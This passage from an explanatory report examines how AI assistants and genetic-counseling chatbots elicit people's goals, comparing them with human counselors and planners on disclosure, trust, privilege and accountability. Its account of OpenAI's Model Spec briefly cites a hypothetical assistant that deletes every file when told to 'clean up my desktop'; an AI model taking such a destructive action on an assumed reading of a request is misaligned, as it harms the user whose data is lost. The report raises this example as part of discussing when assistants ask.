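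In the first experiment, the researchers told four models to name the person's goals, and none asked a question. This is weak evidence of how the models usually behave, since they were instructed to give an answer and no one was there to reply to a question.

In the second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions first. Another language model, which knew the goals, played the person and answered. The table shows the share of fully correct answers from the two models that completed most of the puzzles in both experiments.

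| Puzzle | Gemma, without asking | Gemma, after asking | Qwen, without asking | Qwen, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Making children's snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Delivering packages | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Exploring with rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Pointing satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Asking greatly improved Gemma's results with the blocks but made little difference to its other results. It also improved Qwen's results with the blocks but made all its other results worse. One reason asking did not help more is that both models added goals the person did not have, as Llama had done with investors' preferences. The share of answers with at least one extra goal rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen.

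The models' questions may not have been at fault. The model that played the person sometimes gave false information and at other times listed every goal outright, which made the task much easier. Gemma and Qwen are also far smaller than the best current models. Still, the results show that asking isn't enough if the assistant misuses the answers. Neither model read its list of goals back to the person before finishing, as a genetic counselor does when contracting with a client. If either had, the person could have crossed out any extra goals.

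### What developers tell their assistants to do

Developers of AI assistants have to decide when a model should ask and when it should proceed on an assumption. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate.

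In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline in OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* rank guidelines last in authority, below instructions from users, so a user can tell the assistant to stop asking questions. The notes on the August 2026 update to the Spec mention no change to this rule.

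OpenAI expects more guessing from agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks on their own. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The release notes compare the agent to a consultant who has agreed with a client on the scope of the work. The agent should stay within the actions and costs the user has accepted, and prefer reversible steps.

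Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider users' unstated goals and standards. On long tasks, where waiting for a reply can waste a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are clear and easy to reverse.

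Both companies' rules make sense in the desktop and rent examples, where the user has an answer or will soon notice a wrong guess. They are harder to apply when the user is still forming a goal. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says models should avoid steering users with an agenda and should work to understand their goals. But an assistant with no agenda still has to choose whether to show Tania and Bonnie the farm or the sailboat. It could first ask them to describe a good day in retirement, then offer widely different possibilities and tell them there are many others.

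## Chatbots in genetic counseling and what people tell a machine

There are too few genetic counselors to see everyone who could benefit from a genetic test, so some clinics now have clients use a website or chatbot before the appointment or instead of it. Most of the people in the studies of these tools were facing real decisions about their own health or their children's, whereas the people who talked to Takayanagi's model were playing invented investors.

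### A website before the appointment

In *Impact of a digital platform on genetic counselling encounters*, Mighton, Jan and colleagues (2026) offered genetic screening to 167 Australian families whose children had recently needed urgent genetic tests in the hospital. The screening looked for risks unrelated to the illness that prompted the first test. Parents could have the child screened for childhood conditions, including some with no treatment, and have themselves screened for treatable conditions that begin in adulthood. They could also find out whether they were likely to pass a condition on to another child.

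Before seeing a counselor, parents could use Genetics Adviser, a website that explains these choices with text, videos and stories of example families. Of the 167 families, 119 later saw a counselor. The researchers transcribed 80 sessions. In 29 of them, every parent present had spent at least five minutes on the website, and the researchers compared these with the other 51.

| Average per session | Every parent had used the website | Other sessions |
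|---|---|---|
| Total length | 39.5 minutes | 40.9 minutes |
| Discussion of screening | 19.7 minutes | 24.6 minutes |
| Counselor responding to parents' questions and remarks | 2.1 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Counselor asking about values or understanding | 0.6 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Concerns parents raised | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Questions the website had answered | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Questions the website had not covered | 1.7 | 2.4 |

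The differences in total length and in questions the website had not covered could easily be due to chance. The sessions were about equally long, so families who had all used the website had about three more minutes for other subjects, such as the child's health. An unstated goal might come up in that time, but Mighton and colleagues did not analyze what those conversations achieved.

Counselors also spent less time asking these parents about their values or understanding, which the researchers counted together. The parents may already have worked out what they wanted, or the counselors may have assumed they had. The smaller number of concerns is just as hard to interpret, because the website could have settled parents' worries, or calmer parents could have been more likely to use it.

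One of the 44 families in which every parent had used the website needed a repeat appointment (2%), compared with 11 of the other 75 (15%). The website may have caused some of this difference, but parents chose whether to use it. Among those who answered the surveys, users scored higher than nonusers on a measure of how much people seek information under stress. Couples who both make time for a website may also be better organized or talk to each other more, and would then need fewer appointments anyway. Mighton and colleagues found no demographic differences between users and nonusers, but they did not ask people why they had declined to use the website.

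Of 35 parents who were asked after using the website, 29 said it contained enough information to decide about screening without a counselor. They had also seen a counselor, so they could compare the two. But the question was about information, so parents could truthfully say yes even if the counselor had helped them in some other way.

The website changed some decisions. One parent said, "I initially didn't want to find out at all," but changed their mind after watching the videos. The videos may have corrected a misunderstanding or made screening look more attractive. A counselor who heard this could ask the parent which it was.

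### Trials against a counselor

Randomized trials avoid self-selection. Kaphingst, Kohlmann and colleagues (2024), in *Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models*, randomly assigned 3,073 patients in Utah and New York to be invited either to use a chatbot or to make an appointment with a counselor, usually by phone. The patients did not have cancer, but their family history qualified them for genetic testing. Torr, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *BRCA-DIRECT digital pathway for diagnostic germline genetic testing*, randomly assigned 1,140 British women with breast cancer either to read 21 screens of text and diagrams or to have a phone consultation.

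| Outcome | Chatbot or screens | Counselor |
|---|---|---|
| American trial: completed the chat or appointment | 25.7% | 23.8% |
| American trial: ordered a test | 15.0% | 18.1% |
| American trial: completed a test | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| British trial: agreed to a test | 90.8% | 84.7% |
| British trial: knowledge (0 to 14) | 8.2 | 9.2 |
| British trial: anxiety (20 to 80) | 38.3 | 37.8 |
| British trial: satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.7 | 4.7 |

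Kaphingst and colleagues concluded that the chatbot and the counselor were equivalent because the difference in completed tests was within the five percentage points they had decided in advance to accept. That margin is generous when only about 13% of people completed a test. Clearly more people ordered a test after being invited to see a counselor than after being invited to use the chatbot.

The British women who read the screens were more likely to agree to a test than those in the phone group, but the screens probably don't explain most of the difference. The phone group had 31 more women who did not agree, yet only 14 women in the whole trial withdrew after receiving the information. The other 125 women who did not agree never registered on the website or dropped out at the first questionnaires, before they learned which kind of information they would get.

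In both trials, the chatbot replaced the part of the counselor's work that is most like teaching. *Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services* (Yi, Kaiser-Jackson and colleagues, 2025) describes the American chatbot's script, which asked how many children and siblings the client had, explained the basics, and offered more detail on nine topics, such as what a positive result means. It ended by asking whether the client wanted to go ahead with testing, with the choices "yes," "no" and "I'm not sure yet." It never asked what the client hoped to get out of the conversation, which a counselor would ask when contracting.

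People could type their own questions at any point, but only 41 of the 391 who finished the chat did. Those 41 were less likely than the others to choose testing, as were people who asked for more detail on three or more topics. It may be that people with doubts ask more questions, or that the answers gave them doubts. Either way, a counselor might have helped these people most, but the script could only give them more facts.

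Neither trial tested a machine working entirely on its own. In the American trial, after people used the chatbot, an assistant contacted them to confirm their decision about testing. In the British trial, women could call a counselor on a helpline, and a counselor or genetic nurse delivered any positive result. Kaphingst and colleagues excluded people with a known harmful variant in the family, so Ruth, whose sister carries one, could not have taken part.

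Ruth might be right to decline the test, so a service that leads more people to take it has not necessarily served them better. Regret is a closer measure of whether it has. *Call to action for genetic counseling research in hereditary cancer* reports that in another trial, MAGENTA, people who learned from a website without required counseling had no more regret, anxiety or depression after three months than those required to have counseling. But these were mostly well-educated people recruited online, and three months may be too soon to regret a decision like this.

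*Metrics Used for the Evaluation of Chatbots Providing Cancer Genetic Risk Assessment* (Scalia, Laprise and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of chatbots in cancer genetics and sorts their 136 measures into 16 groups, including satisfaction, ease of use and knowledge. None of the groups is about whether clients worked out what they wanted, and only three studies measured emotional responses.

That review left out language models, which could at least ask Ruth why her sister wants her to have the test. So far researchers have mostly tested what these models know. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* that all four models correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice and true-false questions about thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. Experts, not clients, scored how the models handled 150 real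 cases. NSGC, the genetic counselors' professional society, has published the view that such tools are "supplements—not substitutes," though its members have an obvious interest in not being replaced.

Newer trials go further by delivering results through a website. The plan for one, *A Randomized Hybrid Type I Effectiveness-Implementation Study of an eHealth Delivery Alternative*, assigns some people to read their results online, with a counselor available on request. Its main outcomes are again uptake, knowledge and anxiety.

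### What people will tell a machine

Counselors often say clients open up to them out of trust. Trust could mean that clients are willing to tell the counselor things, believe she cares, expect her to keep their secrets, know that someone is accountable for her advice, or have come to know her over time. A machine might have some of these qualities and lack others, so it makes sense to look for evidence on each.

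Survey researchers have long known that people admit more when no interviewer is present. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* cites a study by Jones and Forrest in which women reported more abortions on a form they filled in themselves than in a personal interview. Other studies found that people reported more stigmatized behavior when a computer played them recorded questions.

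Something similar may happen in genetics. *Designing and Evaluating a Digital Family Health History Tool for Spanish Speakers* describes VICKY, a virtual character that asks people about illness in their family. Users rated their comfort with it at 9.5 out of 10. One man said he didn't have to be scared because "there's nobody looking at you." A woman who found it hard to start a conversation with her doctor said VICKY had made her feel more open. But the study didn't compare VICKY with a human interviewer, so we don't know whether users told it more than they would have told a nurse.

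A recent experiment suggests the opposite, and it is close to an ideal test of whether it matters who is asking. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation. Everyone read the same conversation, which ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Some imagined that a doctor was asking in person. Others saw the conversation on a phone screen, as messages from either a doctor or a chatbot called MindGuideBot.

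People were most willing to disclose private information to the doctor in person (4.78 on average), followed by the doctor on the screen (4.23) and the chatbot (3.85). But the gap between the doctor on the screen and the chatbot could be due to chance. Many people also seem to have misunderstood who they were talking to. Asked whether they had chatted with a machine, those who saw messages from the doctor agreed at an average of 5.1 out of 7, not far below the 5.9 for the chatbot. So the experiment is better evidence that people prefer to talk in person than that they prefer a human to a machine.

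The two sets of findings may both be right. The surveys recorded what people reported, while Alsaad and colleagues asked people to predict what they would say. Survey answers also usually have no consequences for the person giving them, whereas an answer about hearing voices could lead to a diagnosis. People may be happy to tell a machine a secret when nothing will follow from it, but want a person there when the answer could change their treatment.

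All of these studies are about facts or sensitive information, such as whether a woman has had an abortion. She already knows the answer and needs only enough privacy to give it. Privacy could also help a client voice an embarrassing goal, but it won't by itself help her form one. Ruth, for example, may not yet know why she is putting off the test.

Making a chatbot more humanlike might also make people less candid with it. The review of survey methods cites an experiment by Sproull and colleagues in which people gave more socially approved answers to a computer with a humanlike interface than to one that showed only text. Other researchers found little sign of this effect. If it is real, a company that gives its chatbot a face and a warm voice to please clients could learn less from them. Users liked Takayanagi's friendlier advisor more, but it collected no more information about them.

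### Whether the advisor seems to care

Researchers usually measure this part of trust with questionnaires about the working alliance, which includes the bond between client and advisor. That bond can form quickly with a human counselor. MacFarlane, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Into Working Alliance*, surveyed 416 American patients after a single genetic counseling session, which was the first for most of them. The patients rated the bond at 23.5 out of 28 on average.

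Patients reported a stronger bond with their counselor when they felt that the counselor supported their right to choose and when they left feeling more able to deal with their situation. Longer sessions were not associated with stronger bonds. Together, these findings suggest that much of the bond comes from what a counselor says, which a program could copy. But patients answered all the questions at about the same time, so those who liked their counselor may have rated everything more highly.

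People report bonds with machines too. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* found that users, especially lonely ones, reported strong bonds with Clare, an AI for mental health support, within three to five days. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* cites a randomized trial in which users of Therabot, an AI therapist, gave it empathy and trust ratings "comparable to that of human therapists."

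However, comparable scores from separate studies are weak evidence. People who choose to use an AI therapist probably expect to get along with it, and they may expect different things from a machine than from a person. A client could give a program the top score for understanding because it understood more than she thought a program could. Some people notice a difference. *Systematic review exploring human, AI, and hybrid health coaching* reports that clients of human coaches described warmth and authentic connection. Some chatbot users found it easier to share information, but others found the chatbots patronizing or felt lonely using them.

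A better test would assign clients at random and hide who was speaking. *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches* (Barger, 2025) describes a way to do this. Each client chose a personal goal and had a 60-minute session with either a human coach or a simulated AI coach, which appeared as a talking avatar. A person secretly played the AI, a setup known as the Wizard of Oz method. Researchers could use the same method in genetic counseling to see whether clients mention fewer painful goals when they believe they are talking to a machine.

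Even a perfect score would show only that clients felt cared for. *A bridge, not a destination* points out that users may be projecting care onto a system that does not return it. Feeling cared for may be enough to elicit a client's goals, because believing that the advisor cares gets her to speak. But it isn't enough if she later relies on that belief, for example by assuming that a caring advisor would have warned her about a bad investment.

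### A relationship that lasts

Most genetic counseling ends after a session or two, but a financial planner may know a client for decades. The planner who heard about Denise's mother's nursing home can bring it up again ten years later, when one of Denise's sons loses his job and she wants to lend him money.

The evidence on chatbots covers only weeks of use. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* found that parents' ratings of their alliance with an AI called Pat barely changed, from 4.10 after four weeks to 4.04 after twelve. The study compares these ratings with a score of about 3.8 from human psychotherapy, but that score comes from different people with different problems. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, users who reported a stronger alliance with a chatbot also used it more often. The alliance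 may be a cause of the more frequent use or a result of it.

Memory is part of a long relationship, and a program that kept good notes could remember more about a client than a planner with 200 clients could. But the company that runs the program could change it overnight or shut it down. Human advisors leave too, and the Canadian clients' portfolios changed when their advisors left. In both cases, a client would be better protected if she could take her notes with her.

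### Who else can read the conversation

One VICKY user trusted it because she believed that what she said "remains on the computer and nobody else knows it." Many people may assume the same of a chatbot, but in the American trial of the genetics chatbot, the patient's medical record included a note of the chat.

The risk is greater with a chatbot that anyone can use. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) reports that FBI agents seized devices from a Dallas mansion in November 2025 and found 31 documents that the target, Bradley Heppner, had made with Claude to prepare for meetings with his lawyers. He argued that they were privileged, meaning the government could not use them because they were part of his private dealings with his lawyers.

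In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled that Heppner's conversations with Claude were not privileged. Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026) explains that an AI tool has no law license, so talking to it is not talking to a lawyer. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) adds that Heppner used the consumer version of Claude, that the conversations were not confidential, and that his lawyers had not told him to use it. This was the first ruling of its kind, and judges in other courts don't have to follow it.

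Conversations with a financial planner generally aren't privileged either, so a court may be able to order their disclosure even though planners have professional duties to keep them confidential. A genetic counselor at an American clinic is normally bound by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which also covers a chatbot that the clinic runs. If Ruth typed the same worries about her sister into a consumer chatbot at home, HIPAA generally would not protect them.

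There is little evidence on how much clients would hold back if they understood this. *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a survey about sexual health chatbots, found that people were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than details that could identify them. They seem to worry more about someone connecting an illness to them than about a machine knowing of the illness.

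### Who answers for the advice

A client who gets bad advice from a licensed professional can complain to a licensing board or sue. A chatbot can't lose a license or pay damages, so the client has to seek redress from the company behind it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said.

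It is easier to prove that a chatbot got a fare rule wrong than that it misunderstood what someone wanted from retirement. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that people hold back from medical chatbots partly because nobody seems accountable, but they did not measure this. A researcher could test it by telling a random half of users that a named counselor takes responsibility for the chatbot's advice.

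A duty of loyalty requires advisors not only to be competent but to put the client's interests ahead of their own. In the United States, federal law imposes this duty on registered investment advisers, including firms that give advice through software. CFP Board imposes it on the planners it certifies when they give financial advice. Genetic counselors' code of ethics makes clients' interests their primary concern, while an architect's duties to a client depend more on their contract. A general-purpose chatbot has no such registration or license, and it is unsettled whether the company that runs it owes its users any duty of loyalty.

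Scalia and colleagues report that most chatbots for genetic counseling came from the laboratories that sell genetic tests. The American trial used software from one such company, Invitae, although the research team wrote the script. A laboratory earns money when the client agrees to a test at the end of the chat. Some human counselors work for laboratories too, but a counselor can cite her professional code if her employer wants her to push Ruth toward a test.

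Even a duty of loyalty would not prevent sincere mistakes, such as those of financial advisors who buy the same poor investments for themselves.

### What law and design could supply

Laws, licenses and contracts make human advisors keep secrets and answer for their mistakes, and lawmakers could write similar rules for machines. Bloomberg Government suggests that businesses set up legal chatbots as agents of their lawyers, which might bring the conversations under attorney-client privilege. A clinic could similarly put its chatbot under a named counselor who is responsible for what it tells clients.

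A chatbot has no personal experience to draw on, and no law can change that. Some genetic counselors have had genetic counseling or testing themselves, and can tell a client what it was like to wait for a result. When a mother admits that she feels guilty about passing fragile X syndrome to her son, it may also comfort her that a person who could have thought badly of her did not. Reassurance from a program may mean less to her because she never expected it to blame her, but she might find it easier to tell the program for the same reason.

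These advantages can conflict. If a counselor reads every chat, they can notice a mistake or a client in distress, but the client no longer feels unobserved. To find out how much this affects what clients say, a clinic could randomly tell clients either that a counselor will read the whole conversation or that the counselor will see only a summary the client has approved. It could then compare which goals the two groups mention, and ask them a few months later whether they left out anything they had wanted to say.
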